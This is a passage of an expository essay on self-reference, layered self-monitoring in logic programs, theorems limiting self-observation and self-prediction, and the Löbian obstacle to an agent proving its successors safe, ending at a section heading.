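Layer 1 now reads its own flags, so the graph has an arrow from "flagged" to itself, but the program still passes because the arrow is not negative. The computer flags the red box, then the box below it, then the one below that, and stops at the floor. New flags never cancel old ones, just as new truth values never cancel old ones in Kripke's construction. For programs of this kind, a layer can safely use its own results as long as it does not draw conclusions from the absence of a result.

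### When the observer influences the observed

In the example so far, information only moves upwards. A designer will usually want some of it to come back down, since there is little point in monitoring a robot if the results never affect what it does. Suppose layer 1 predicts whether layer 0 will press a button, and layer 0 presses it only if layer 1 has not predicted this:

```
act        if  not predicted     (layer 0)
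predicted  if  act               (layer 1)
```

This example is also invented, but its rules have the same form as a pair that Apt and colleagues use as an example of a program that fails their test. A negative arrow leads from act to predicted, and another arrow leads back. The test rejects the program because this loop contains a negative arrow. Act would have to be numbered higher than predicted, and predicted at least as high as act.

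The rejection is justified because the program has no supported model. Read as plain implications, the rules have the minimal model {predicted}, in which layer 1 predicts an act that never happens. This prediction has no support, because its only rule requires the act. If we add the act, the act has no support, because its only rule requires that there be no prediction. If neither holds, the first rule fails. This is the same problem as the contrary agent, except that the predictor is a layer of the agent's own mind.

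The test also rejects some harmless programs, because it depends only on the wording of the rules. For example, the first rule could be "act if ordered and not predicted". If nobody has ordered the robot to press the button, it does not press it, layer 1 predicts nothing, and there is no contradiction, but the program still fails the test. Tarski's fixed levels exclude harmless remarks by Nixon and Jones for the same reason. The designer gets a guarantee that holds whatever the facts are, but loses programs that would have worked in most cases.

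Real machines take time to react, and the rules above ignore this. Suppose that layer 1 needs one step to read layer 0's latest record, and then predicts that layer 0 will do the same again. Number the steps 0, 1, 2 and so on:

```
act(t)          if  not predicted(t)
predicted(t+1)  if  act(t)
```

There is no prediction at step 0, because layer 1 has not read anything yet. We can now work out the rest one step at a time:

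| Step | Does layer 1 predict the act? | Does layer 0 act? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | yes |
| 1 | yes | no |
| 2 | no | yes |
| 3 | yes | no |

The contradiction has become an oscillation. From step 1 onwards, each prediction correctly describes what layer 0 did one step earlier but is wrong about what layer 0 does now. Electronics engineers use the same effect to make simple clocks by connecting an odd number of inverters (circuits whose output is off when their input is on, and on when it is off) in a ring.

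In its original form, the test still rejects these rules. It draws one point for the relation act, whatever the value of t, so it finds the same loop as before. For a fixed number of steps, we can avoid this by writing separate relations act₀, predicted₁, act₁ and so on. For an endless run, we can use *local stratification*, a later version of the test that draws a point for every statement, such as act(3). The arrows then lead from act(3) to predicted(3), from there to act(2), and so on down to predicted(0), where they end. Layers 0 and 1 now influence each other, but the order of the time steps prevents a loop, as the order of the layers did before, because each statement depends only on earlier ones or on a prediction already recorded.

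The chain has to end somewhere. If time had no first step, the rules would allow the robot to act at every even step or at every odd step, without determining which. As with truth predicates, levels work only if they are well-founded.

Could a cleverer layer 1 make correct predictions? It might notice the pattern and predict that layer 0 will do the opposite of what it did last time. But then it predicts no act at step 1, so layer 0 acts at step 1, and at each later step the same thing happens. Layer 0 now acts every time, and layer 1 never predicts it. No other method works either, since layer 0 is a contrary agent. A layer 2 that reads the prediction and forecasts the opposite, however, is right at every step:

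forecast(t) if not predicted(t).

A higher layer's forecast of layer 0 stays right as long as layer 0 cannot read it. An observer in a higher layer can therefore be perfectly reliable about a part of the agent that it does not influence.

*Why Can the Brain (and Not a Computer) Make Sense of the Liar Paradox?* (Fraser, Solé and De las Cuevas, 2021) suggests that people cope with the liar in a similar way. In its model, the brain has one module for conscious experience and another for reasoning, and each affects the other. The brain cannot think that a sentence is true and think that it is false at the same moment. It reaches one conclusion, later the opposite one, and later still remembers having reached both, so it never has to be in an impossible state. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiment, and the contrast with computers in its title is unconvincing. It argues that a computer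 gets caught in an endless loop. The robot's two rules also alternate without end, but any computer can run them for four steps, store the results and report that they alternate.

Fraser and colleagues admit that a contradiction avoided by adding an index, such as time, returns at a higher level. This happens in the robot if layer 0 has the rule that it acts only if layer 1 *never* predicts the act, at any step. If layer 1 never predicts it, layer 0 acts at step 0, and layer 1 predicts the act at step 1. If layer 1 does predict it at some step, layer 0 never acts, so layer 1 never has a record from which to predict it. Both cases are contradictory. In the graph, act(0) now depends on predicted(1), which depends on act(0), so the local test also rejects the rule. Time-indexing therefore prevents contradictions in rules about particular moments, but not in rules about all moments at once.

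### The price of a layer and the layer that nobody reads

Each added layer uses computing resources, and the amount depends on what the layer does. In a tower of interpreters, every real copy of the interpreter slows down everything below it. Des Rivières notes that people typically measure this slowdown in orders of magnitude. If each copy makes the program ten times slower, three extra copies make it a thousand times slower. He therefore doubts that reflective languages are practical unless the machine can remove levels that are no longer needed, which he says 3-Lisp's interpreter allows.

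Layers that only read records slow the agent down much less, because layer 0 doesn't have to wait for them, but they fall behind. If each layer needs one step to read what the layer below has written, layer 5 describes what layer 0 did five steps ago, based on records passed through the four layers in between. A correction from layer 5 may arrive too late to matter, and any detail that layer 1 leaves out of its records is also missing from every layer above it.

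No layer reads the highest layer's records, however many layers the agent has. If layer 2 wrongly excuses the robot for leaving a light box on the floor, only a layer 3 could detect the error, and nothing would check layer 3. Practical systems accept this. *Core Patterns of Object-Oriented Meta-Architectures* describes software in which data have a model, the model has a meta-model, and so on up to a topmost level. Even 3-Lisp, where every level officially has another above it, depends on machinery that its programs cannot inspect. According to des Rivières, the interpreter does not expose how it handles errors or reclaims unused memory.

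An agent can have an outside observer, such as an engineer or a second agent, read its highest layer. It can also let the highest layer read its own earlier records. This breaks the rule that no layer reads its own records, but it causes no contradiction if each record depends only on older ones, because the records are then ordered by time instead of by layer. Only the newest records remain unread, and the agent can read those one step later.

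This arrangement does not provide an independent check, so the machine can have von Foerster's blind spot. Suppose a fault makes layer 2 treat every red box as heavy. When layer 2 later reviews its decision to excuse the robot for not lifting a light red box, it can read all the old records, but it applies the same faulty standard and finds nothing wrong.

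## Can part of a physical system observe the whole of it?

A layered agent always leaves its newest and highest records unread. Adding memory can't fully solve this. A simple count shows that no memory in the robot's workshop, however large, can record the complete present state of the workshop, including the memory itself, for every state the workshop might be in.

### An observer with two bits

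Take a whole that consists of three bits, a, b and c. The observer is made of a and b, and c is the rest of the world. The whole has eight states, but the observer has only four in which to record anything:

| Observer's bits (a, b) | States of the whole (a, b, c) |
|---|---|
| 00 | 000 or 001 |
| 01 | 010 or 011 |
| 10 | 100 or 101 |
| 11 | 110 or 111 |

Giving the observer more memory doesn't let it determine the full state of the whole, because every bit added to the observer is also added to the whole. If r bits lie outside the observer, each of its states is compatible with 2^r states of the whole. With ten bits outside, that is 1,024 states, whether the observer has twenty bits or a billion.

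The observer could still copy c into b. If b starts at 0 and the copying works, then b = c afterwards. An observer that assumes this can infer the whole state from its own two bits, so 00 means 000, 01 means 011, and so on. Ordinary measurement works like this. But if the copying fails and leaves the whole in state 010, the observer's bits are 01, just as they would be in state 011. The observer can look at c again, but then it has to assume that the second look worked. Its knowledge of the whole depends on an assumption about the mechanism that nothing in its present state can confirm.

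Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved the general result: no observer can distinguish all present states of a system that contains it. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) restates the theorem in terms of restrictions. The restriction of a state of the whole is the observer's share of it, like the first two bits above. The argument needs two assumptions:

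- The observer's record is part of the observer's own state.
- At least two states of the whole have the same restriction.

The observer is in the same condition in those two states, so it holds the same record and cannot tell them apart. This step does not rely on comparing numbers of states, so it also covers infinite systems, where counting alone would prove nothing (there are as many even numbers as whole numbers). Nor does it depend on how states change, so it holds whether or not the world is deterministic.

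The theorem is about *present* states. The observer may find out later what c was, but it needs a bit to store the answer. If both its bits are already in use, it has to overwrite something it had stored about itself.

Quantum mechanics further limits what an observer can measure. Two quantum systems can be entangled, which means that their joint state contains correlations missing from the descriptions of each system alone. Breuer concludes that an observer cannot measure such correlations between itself and something outside it. *Subjective decoherence in quantum measurements* (Breuer, 1996) applies this to a measuring apparatus, which cannot determine whether it and the measured object are jointly in a superposition of several results or in an ordinary state of uncertainty about one result. The apparatus may systematically mistake the first for the second, although an outside observer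 could in principle tell them apart. The quantum version also needs an extra assumption. *Information Systems Self-description and Quantum Measurement Problem* points out that Breuer's theorem does not specify the observer's share of a quantum state, so he had to propose an answer separately.

*Undecidable classical properties of observers* (Aerts, 2018) uses a diagonal argument to reach a similar conclusion, that every observer has some definite property it cannot observe perfectly. The argument assumes that an observer who can test a definite property perfectly can also run the test with "yes" and "no" swapped, which is the reversal the liar paradox depends on.

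### Predicting oneself

In 1950 the philosopher Karl Popper argued that a predicting machine could not fully predict its own future states even if the world were deterministic. Svozil notes in *Physical Unknowables* that Popper drew on Tristram Shandy, the hero of Laurence Sterne's novel, who writes his life story more slowly than he lives it. In Russell's version, Shandy takes two years to record his first two days, so he falls further behind the longer he writes.

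A machine that predicts itself has the same trouble. To work out its complete state at noon, it has to predict what all its parts will do until then, including the parts making the prediction. Suppose it needs ten steps to simulate one. Forecasting its next thousand steps then takes ten thousand, so the forecast is finished nine thousand steps too late. A faster machine has the same problem, because it also has more steps to predict before noon.

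Popper also worried that the machine needs a description of its present state to calculate its future, but taking in that description changes the state.

These arguments rule out a general method, but many individual forecasts remain possible. For example, if the robot is going to erase its memory at noon and switch itself off, it can say in one short sentence what its entire memory will contain then, without simulating anything.

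In 1960, Donald MacKay, a British physicist who studied the brain, made a related point about people. Suppose a scientist knows Ann's brain in every detail and predicts that she will choose tea. If Ann reads the forecast and believes it, her brain is no longer in the state the scientist based it on, so the forecast may be wrong. The scientist could allow for this and look for a forecast that comes true if Ann believes it. But its truth would then depend on her believing it, so she would not necessarily be mistaken to reject it. MacKay concluded that Ann is not obliged to accept such a forecast, even though a bystander who knows what she will believe ought to accept it.

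In *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, Wolpert (2017) considers earlier arguments about self-prediction too informal and partly wrong. For example, he rejects the claim that a forecast cannot allow for the effect of someone learning it. Control engineers routinely make this adjustment. If the robot's battery would last sixty minutes and reading the forecast uses one minute of charge, the correct forecast is fifty-nine. This is a fair reply to the claim he quotes, but it does not affect MacKay's argument, which already grants that the scientist can make the adjustment.

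### A question that defeats any device

Wolpert's own theorem assumes almost nothing about physics. Let U be the set of possible histories of the universe, each one complete from beginning to end. An inference device consists of two functions on U:

- X(u) is the device's setup in history u, which includes the question it is considering.
- Y(u) is its answer in history u, either "yes" or "no". Each answer occurs in some history.

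Let Γ(u) be anything that varies between histories u, such as the weather at noon. The device infers Γ if, for every possible value γ, there is a setup x such that, in every history where X(u) = x, the answer Y(u) is "yes" if and only if Γ(u) = γ. The definition covers observation and memory as well as prediction. A device that gets the right answer by accident still satisfies it.

Even so, every device fails to infer something. Let Γ be Y, the device's own answer. To infer it, the device would need a setup for the value "no", and in every history with that setup,

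Y(u) is "yes" if and only if Y(u) is "no".

A device that is part of a physical system cannot correctly answer every question about that system. If we ask it "Is your answer to this question 'no'?", both "yes" and "no" are wrong, however much computing power it has. In a deterministic world, the same problem arises for questions about the past. We could ask the device this evening whether the world was, this morning, in one of the states that lead it to answer "no" tonight, and it could not be reliably right about that either.

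Wolpert uses the theorem to argue against the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who imagined an intellect that could calculate the entire future from the present. If the intellect is part of the universe, there is at least one question it cannot answer correctly. Adding a second intellect to answer that question, and an overseer to decide which of the two to consult, does not solve the problem. The overseer and the two intellects together form one device that gives its own answer, and that device cannot answer the same question correctly either.

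The proof is so short because it shows that the device fails only on questions about its own answer. It gives no reason to expect the device to be wrong about the weather, or even about most of its own behavior. An earlier result of Wolpert's, which Svozil quotes, is closer to Popper's concern with speed. It states that no computer inside the universe can process information as fast as the universe does.

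### Would a higher component complete the picture?

Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024) ask in *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* whether a system with a suitable higher component could represent itself completely. They consider a finite system interacting with a finite environment, and assume that the two are not entangled and that all information between them passes through a boundary of N bits.

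To get a meaningful result from these bits, the system needs an internal standard of comparison, as we need a ruler to measure length. A physical mechanism, Q, provides this standard and reads m of the bits on the boundary. Building Q takes many more than m bits, unless m is very small, because Q must also contain the machinery that turns its readings into results.

Their theorem states that the system cannot use Q to determine how large Q is, how many bits Q reads, or what Q does with every possible input. The same holds for any other such mechanism, whether it belongs to the system, one of its components or something outside. Their proof again relies on counting. They argue that the m bits Q has access to are too few to count the bits Q is made of.

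This step is not justified, because a counter can be much smaller than what it counts. Ten bits can represent any number up to 1,023. A camera with a narrow view can scan a large plan piece by piece, and a robot can store its own plan in a file, much as a self-printing program contains its own text. Fields and colleagues make a better argument using a theorem by Edward Moore, which states that no finite series of tests from outside can determine what a black box does. Even if a lamp has lit up for each of a thousand button presses, a hidden counter may switch it off at press 1,001. A tester can rule this out with knowledge that doesn't come from the tests, such as a limit on the number of internal states together with a way to restart the box.

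The theorem therefore limits what a system can learn by observing itself. Fields and colleagues state that it does not prevent a system from having a self-model, or a higher component from using a model of a lower one. But the system cannot derive such a model from observation alone or fully confirm it by observation. The theorem allows a plan in a file, for example, because an engineer put it there.

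Every system can receive inputs that its model does not predict, and a corollary is that adding layers cannot change this. Each new layer is another finite mechanism with limited access to the other layers, and it also enlarges the system that the model has to cover.

One of their examples is an artificial neural network with a switch for training mode. They claim that the network cannot represent to itself which mode it is in, and that sending it the switch's position would not help because the position never varies within a mode. But the position does vary between modes, so a network that received it could respond differently in each. The theorem is about the complete function that the network computes, which is far more than one bit about its mode.

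The same distinction matters for the layered robot. Layer 1 counts how often layer 0 has dropped the black box. By the theorem, layer 1 cannot work out from the records alone what layer 0 would do in every situation it might meet, but it can count correctly without knowing this. Fields and colleagues also conclude that one component cannot deterministically control another. Yet a reflective procedure in 3-Lisp can change the state of the level below with a known effect, because the designer knew how both levels work. The theorem is a good reason to give up on complete observation, but layered observation doesn't need to be complete.

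Fields and colleagues go further and call self-knowledge "fundamentally confabulatory", meaning that people and other systems largely make it up. This does not follow from self-knowledge being incomplete. A street map that leaves out the drains is incomplete, but the streets it shows are still real. For the human case, they cite better evidence from the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who found that people often explain their own behaviour by shared theories of what causes such behaviour, and miss the actual causes. That finding is about people and does not depend on a theorem about boundaries.

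The theorems support the claims that no part of a system can observe every present state of the whole and that no device can correctly predict everything about itself. Self-models can still be useful within these limits. The robot's belief that its gripper can lift two kilograms is a self-model consisting of one number. The robot can test it by trying to lift a two-kilogram box, and if the box stays on the floor, the robot has a good reason to lower the number. Fields and colleagues describe how an immune system attacks whatever it recognises as foreign and treats everything else as part of the body. This is an even cruder way to represent oneself, and it sometimes fails, as in autoimmune diseases, but animals depend on it to stay alive.

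### Two halves that observe each other

If one part of a system cannot observe the whole, perhaps two halves could do so together by observing each other. In *Modeling observers as physical systems representing the world from within*, Realpe-Gómez (2018) conjectures that the self in the brain consists of two complementary processes that model each other, much as each strand of DNA is a template for the other. He suggests that this may help explain why the brain has two hemispheres, and that other self-aware systems should have a similar architecture.

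Self-printing programs can have this structure. The first half stores the text of the second, and the second half reconstructs the first from that text and prints both.

The method completely describes a fixed text, but it assumes that what each half describes stays the same, and the state of a working system changes. Suppose that each half has n bits and must always hold a complete record of the other half's present state. The state of one half then determines the state of the other, so the whole has at most 2^n states, whereas 2n independent bits would have 2^(2n). With one bit in each half, for example, the only possible states might be 00 and 11. The halves record each other completely, but they have no memory left for anything else. Similarly, the sequence of one DNA strand determines the sequence of the other, so the second strand adds no information.

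A delay removes this restriction but loses completeness. If the halves exchange their contents at every step, each holds what the other held one step earlier. Together they contain the whole's complete earlier state, but neither contains it alone.

Two halves that answer questions about each other run into a second theorem of Wolpert's. He calls two devices distinguishable if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. Two such devices, say Alice and Bob, cannot infer each other's answers:

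1. If Alice infers Bob's answer, she has a setup in which her answer is always the same as his. She considers the question "Is Bob's answer 'yes'?"
2. If Bob infers Alice's answer, he has a setup in which his answer is always the opposite of hers. He considers the question "Is Alice's answer 'no'?"
3. Both setups can occur in the same history. In that history their answers would have to be the same and also opposite.

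In any group of distinguishable devices, at most one can infer all the others. This is consistent with a layered design, where a monitor reads the other parts but they do not read it.

Alice and Bob can escape the theorem if their questions are linked. Suppose a mechanism ensures that they always consider the same question, either whether the other's answer is "yes" or whether it is "no". They are both right on the first question whenever their answers agree, and on the second whenever their answers differ. But on the first question, "yes" from both is as correct as "no" from both. As with the truth-teller, nothing determines which answer they should give, so we learn nothing about the rest of the world from their being right.

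The halves could also take turns examining each other, with the half being examined keeping still. Each record is correct when it is made, but goes out of date when the examined half starts working again. Taking turns is useful if the halves have different faults, because each can then find mistakes that the other would miss in its own records, but halves that mirrored each other would share their faults.

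Realpe-Gómez offers no experiment to test the conjecture about the brain. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one hemisphere to treat severe epilepsy, and patients can keep a sense of self afterwards. So if the self depends on two processes that model each other, both must be able to fit in one hemisphere.

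## Can an agent trust its own reasoning, or its successor's, level by level?

No device can correctly predict everything about itself, but an agent may not need such predictions if it can rely on how it makes decisions. Suppose the block-moving robot is about to install an improved version of its program. If the robot could predict every move the new version will make, the new version would hardly be an improvement. The robot therefore needs a general reason to approve the new version, for example that it makes a move only after proving the move safe. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares study how an agent could reason reliably about successors far more intelligent than itself. The title refers to the writer Vernor Vinge, who argued that nobody can predict in detail what a more intelligent being will do.

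### Löb's theorem

Let T be a consistent theory that contains enough arithmetic and whose axioms a computer can list. Write □φ for the arithmetic sentence that expresses "T proves φ". The reflection principle for T consists of the sentences □φ → φ, for every φ. Anyone who accepts T would probably accept these too, but in 1955 Martin Löb proved the following:

If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

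So T proves "if T proves φ, then φ" only when it also proves φ. If it proved the whole reflection principle, it would prove every sentence, including 0 = 1. Gödel's second theorem is a special case, because □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent to the claim that T is consistent.

The proof needs three facts about provability:

- Necessitation: if T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- Distribution: T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
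- Introspection: T proves □φ → □□φ.

Now assume that T proves □φ → φ. It then proves each of these lines:

1. C ↔ (□C → φ), by the diagonal lemma.
2. □C → □(□C → φ), from line 1 by Necessitation and Distribution.
3. □C → (□□C → □φ), from line 2 by Distribution.
4. □C → □φ, from line 3 by Introspection.
5. □C → φ, from line 4 and the assumption.
6. C, from lines 1 and 5.
7. □C, from line 6 by Necessitation.
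8. φ, from lines 5 and 7.

C is Curry's sentence with "provable" in place of "true". Curry's argument proves any sentence because the T-schema lets us infer a sentence from the claim that it is true, and vice versa. Provability does not generally allow both inferences, so Löb's argument proves φ only if T already proves □φ → φ.

### The obstacle for an agent that acts on proof

Suppose the robot performs an act a only if T proves Safe(a), and that installing a successor counts as an act. The successor uses the same theory and the same rule. The robot would like to reason as follows:

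1. The successor will perform a only if T proves Safe(a).
2. If T proves Safe(a), then a is safe.
3. So the successor will perform only safe acts.

The robot can establish line 1 by reading the successor's program. But line 2 is an instance of the reflection principle for T. If T proved line 2 for every act, then by Löb's theorem T would prove that every act is safe, including the dangerous ones. The robot therefore cannot use this argument to accept a successor that reasons exactly as it does. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem, which became known as the Löbian obstacle, in 2013.

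The problem also arises without self-modification. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, describes a machine that may act once it has proved some sentence A. It builds an assistant to search for proofs in the theory T, and the assistant reports that it has found a proof of A. The machine still can't act until it has checked that proof line by line, although it already knows how the check will turn out. Even without an assistant, the machine can get stuck if it has a short proof that T proves A but the shortest proof of A itself is too long for any computer to write down.

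We could let the machine act on □A as well as on A. Weaver gives two cases in which this does not help:

- The machine needs "for every n, A(n)". It has proved that T proves A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on, but it cannot infer the general statement.
- The machine has proved "A or □A". Either way A ought to be true, but the machine may have no proof of A and no proof of □A.

The case with numbers remains however T is repaired. Let A(n) be "n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in T". T proves the statement "for every n, T proves A(n)", because either n is not such a code, which T can prove by checking n, or n is such a code, in which case T is inconsistent and proves everything. If T could then infer "for every n, A(n)", it would prove its own consistency.

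A more generous rule might cover all these cases at once. Call an act fit if it is safe or T proves that it is fit. The diagonal lemma supplies a formula with this property:

Fit(a) ↔ (Safe(a) or □Fit(a)).

If a robot acts on proofs of Fit(a), then □Fit(a) → Fit(a) follows immediately from the definition of Fit. By Löb's theorem, T therefore proves Fit(a) for every act a, and the robot would do anything, even though it seems to need a proof of safety somewhere, if only at the end of a long chain.

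### Trust that runs down

The traditional remedy is to put the theories in levels. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic. Let T₁ be T₀ with the reflection principle for T₀, let T₂ be T₁ with the reflection principle for T₁, and so on. A robot that uses T₃ can accept a successor that uses T₂, because T₃ proves that whatever T₂ proves is true. The supply then runs out:

| Robot | Its theory | Theory of a successor it can accept |
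|---|---|---|
| original | T₃ | T₂ |
| first successor | T₂ | T₁ |
| second successor | T₁ | T₀ |
| third successor | T₀ | none in the series |

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, cite a similar arrangement in the proof assistant Nuprl. A rule lets the user infer φ from "φ is provable", and each use of the rule has a level. When the rule is used at level 3, for example, the proof of φ may use the rule only at levels below 3.

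Starting at a higher level only postpones the end. A robot could begin with the theory at level ω, which combines all the finite levels, but its first successor would have to use a finite level, perhaps T₁₀₀₀, and each later successor a lower one. Any descending sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps. This well-foundedness prevents Yablo's paradox in Tarski's hierarchy, but it also means that trust by levels can extend through only finitely many successors.

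A robot that wants to improve itself also has to install a successor that can prove less mathematics than its current program. For example, T₁ proves that T₀ is consistent, but T₀ does not.

### A series with no last theory

Could the series go on for ever in the direction of trust? Take a sequence of theories U₀, U₁, U₂ and so on, each of which contains T and the reflection principle for the *next* theory. Every robot could then have a successor. But this series is inconsistent. Let D be the sentence "every theory in the series is inconsistent":

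1. Suppose that T proves D. Each Uₙ contains T, so Uₙ proves that Uₙ₊₁ is inconsistent.
2. By its reflection principle, Uₙ also proves that Uₙ₊₁ is consistent. So every Uₙ is inconsistent, and D holds.
3. T can carry out this reasoning, so T proves □D → D.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves D.
5. By lines 1 and 2, every theory in the series really is inconsistent.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found a way to block line 3. Let Z(n) be the statement "n is not the code of a proof of a contradiction in ZF", where ZF is the standard set theory. Instead of the reflection principle for Uₙ₊₁, the theory Uₙ now has the weaker axioms

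Z(n) → (if Uₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ).

If ZF is consistent, T can prove Z(0), Z(1), Z(2) and so on by checking each number, so every Uₙ still proves the reflection principle for the next theory. But T cannot prove that Z(n) holds for every n, because that would prove ZF consistent. So T cannot show that each theory proves the next one consistent, and the argument fails at line 3.

The repaired series is consistent if ZF is. A contradiction in U₀ would require a false axiom. That axiom could be false only if Z(0) were true and U₁ proved something false, which would require Z(1) to be true and U₂ to prove something false, and so on without end. A contradiction in U₀ would therefore let us prove Z(n) for every n, using a theory far weaker than ZF. ZF would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out if ZF is consistent.

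Even after the repair, the old argument produces a contradiction if we add the assumption that Z(n) holds for every n. U₀ can carry out this argument, so it proves that Z(n) fails for some n. This means a robot using U₀ believes that ZF is inconsistent, although the construction depends on ZF being consistent.

### The procrastination paradox

The endless series has a second defect, which affects what the robots do. Suppose that a line of robots has orders to get a button pressed at some time. Robot n uses the theory Uₙ. It presses the button unless Uₙ proves Hₙ, the sentence "if robot n leaves the button to robot n + 1, someone will press it". In that case it leaves the button. Robot n can reason like this:

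1. Suppose I leave the button to robot n + 1. If that robot presses it, the job is done.
2. If it leaves the button too, then Uₙ₊₁ proves Hₙ₊₁.
3. By the reflection principle for Uₙ₊₁, Hₙ₊₁ is true. Since robot n + 1 leaves the button, someone will press it.
4. In both cases someone presses the button, so Hₙ holds.

Every robot in the line finds this proof and leaves the button to the next, so none ever presses it. This is the procrastination paradox. Each robot relies on a later one, much as each sentence in Yablo's list refers to later sentences, and the line has no last robot that would have to press the button itself.

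The paradox arises only when the goal has no deadline. If the robots have to get the button pressed by noon, the last robot before noon cannot leave it to another, so it presses the button. A rule such as "never overwrite this file" also avoids the paradox, because it can be broken only if a particular robot overwrites the file at a particular time. One solution is therefore to give agents goals whose value depends less and less on the distant future. But we might not want that, since we might care a great deal whether something good lasts forever.

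### Parametric polymorphism

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's other method lets every robot use the same theory. Add to T a symbol κ for some natural number, without specifying which. For every formula φ(κ), the new theory Tκ has the axiom

if κ > 0 and Tκ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

Parametric polymorphism uses a theory, Tκ, that contains a reflection principle for itself, but each use of the principle lowers the parameter κ by one. Löb's theorem does not make Tκ inconsistent, because Tκ cannot prove that κ is greater than 0.

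We can show that Tκ is consistent by interpreting κ as a natural number. If κ is 0, the new axioms are trivially true. Suppose they are true when κ is n. Then every theorem of Tκ is too. So if Tκ proves φ(κ), then φ(n) is true, which is what the axioms require when κ is n + 1. By induction, the new axioms are true for every natural number κ.

Now let Safe(κ, r) mean that robot r and all its successors do no harm for the next κ steps. Robot r checks directly that its own next step is harmless, and installs a successor s only if Tκ proves Safe(κ, s). (Carrying on unchanged counts as installing a copy.) Tκ proves Safe(κ, r) as follows:

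1. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove.
2. If κ is greater than 0, r's next step is harmless.
3. If r then installs s, Tκ proves Safe(κ, s). By the new axiom, Safe(κ − 1, s).
4. One harmless step followed by κ − 1 harmless steps makes κ harmless steps.

So the robot can install a copy of itself, and the copy can do the same. Since any number can serve as κ, we can conclude from outside that no robot in the line ever does harm.

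The robots cannot draw this conclusion. They can prove only that they are safe for κ steps, and they cannot rule out that κ is 0. It is also unclear what it would mean for an agent to believe in such a number, which measures nothing in the world. A robot ordered to get the button pressed within κ steps has to press it at once, because κ might be 0. This prevents procrastination, but it also stops the robot from waiting when a short delay would be better.

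### An implementation in higher-order logic

Fallenstein and Kumar implemented a related method, model polymorphism, in HOL4, a proof assistant for higher-order logic (HOL), which assigns types to its expressions much as simple type theory does. They use two copies of the logic, "inner HOL", which is the formal object they study, and "outer HOL", in which they prove things about it. To show in outer HOL that whatever inner HOL proves is true, they need a model of inner HOL. By Gödel's second theorem, outer HOL cannot prove from its own axioms that such a model exists. They therefore assume a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size too large to reach from smaller sizes by forming power sets or by combining fewer than that many smaller sets.

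This assumption justifies proofs in inner HOL that do not use the assumption themselves. If the inner proofs assume one such cardinal, outer HOL has to assume two, one inside the other. In general, outer HOL needs t + 1 nested cardinals to justify proofs that assume t of them.

Let Safe(t, v) now mean that version v of a system, and any versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. The system may install v only with a proof in inner HOL that

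for every t, if there are t nested cardinals, then Safe(t, v).

Suppose we assume three nested cardinals to show that the original system is safe for three updates. By the reflection principle, the first update is safe for two more, because its proof assumes only two cardinals. The second is safe for one more and the third for none. This is the same countdown as with T₃, T₂, T₁ and T₀, but here t is a variable. Every version has to meet the same requirement and can impose it on the next, so nobody has to decide the number of updates in advance.

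Covering every t requires assuming any finite number of nested cardinals, so the levels are now in the assumptions about infinity rather than in the theories. Fallenstein and Kumar note that assuming a Mahlo cardinal, which is larger still, would be more than enough, and that set theorists often do so. This is still a lot to assume just to show that an operating system does not overwrite a file.

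Writing the software also revealed a problem that the theory had not. HOL definitions can contain type variables, and Fallenstein and Kumar use one for the universe of sets in which they build their model. If the inner proof refers to the same variable, their program requires this universe to be smaller than itself. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), attributes the most important unforeseen difficulty to HOL's type variables. The project implemented the reflection principles in about 1,800 lines of code and another 1,000 lines of proof scripts, but left even toy agents for later.

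### Assertible instead of true

The attempts so far keep the step from "provable" to "true" and restrict who may take it. Weaver replaces truth with a weaker notion. A sentence is assertible if there is a perfect justification for asserting it. Write W(φ) for "φ is assertible", where φ may itself contain W. The rules for "and", "or" and "for all" resemble those for truth, and if φ → ψ and φ are both assertible, so is ψ. There is also a principle that Weaver calls capture:

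φ → W(φ).

The principle φ → W(φ) holds because a proof of φ must be recognisable as a proof, so it also shows that φ is assertible. The converse, W(φ) → φ, is not included. Accepting it would mean endorsing all proofs at once, including any that rely on this very principle, which Weaver considers circular. For similar reasons, we cannot assume that W(φ) is either true or false.

A liar sentence L is equivalent to ¬W(L). If L holds, then L is not assertible, but by capture it is. So L is false, and by capture its negation is assertible. To get a contradiction, we would also have to show that L is not assertible. This would follow from the converse of capture, that every assertible sentence is true, because L is false. Without the converse, we can prove only that if L is assertible, so is a contradiction.

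Let S be a theory that extends Peano arithmetic. Adding these rules to S, along with an axiom stating that all the other axioms are assertible, gives a system that proves that all its own theorems are assertible. The proof goes line by line through an arbitrary derivation, much as Tarski(S) proves that the theorems of S are true. Löb's theorem does not apply, because the conclusion is W(φ), not φ.

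If we let the machine act on W(A), it can act in all of Weaver's cases:

- If the assistant has proved A, then A is assertible. The same holds if the machine knows only that a proof exists.
- If the system proves each A(n), then each A(n) is assertible. By the rule for "for all", so is the general statement.
- If "A or □A" holds, A is assertible by capture in one case and because it is a theorem in the other.

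This is safe for arithmetic statements. Weaver proves that if S is sound and A is a false sentence of arithmetic, the system never proves W(A), W(W(A)), or any statement that applies W to A more times.

The longer versions matter for a line of successors. Suppose the successor acts when it has proved W(Safe(a)). Its parent can conclude only W(W(Safe(a))), a grandparent only W(W(W(Safe(a)))), and so on, so there are levels again, now going upwards without end. Allowing the robot to act on a statement with any number of W's does not always help, because the robot may know that its successor will have proved such a statement without knowing how many W's it contains. The robot then has no particular statement to act on.

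### Dropping an assumption of the proof

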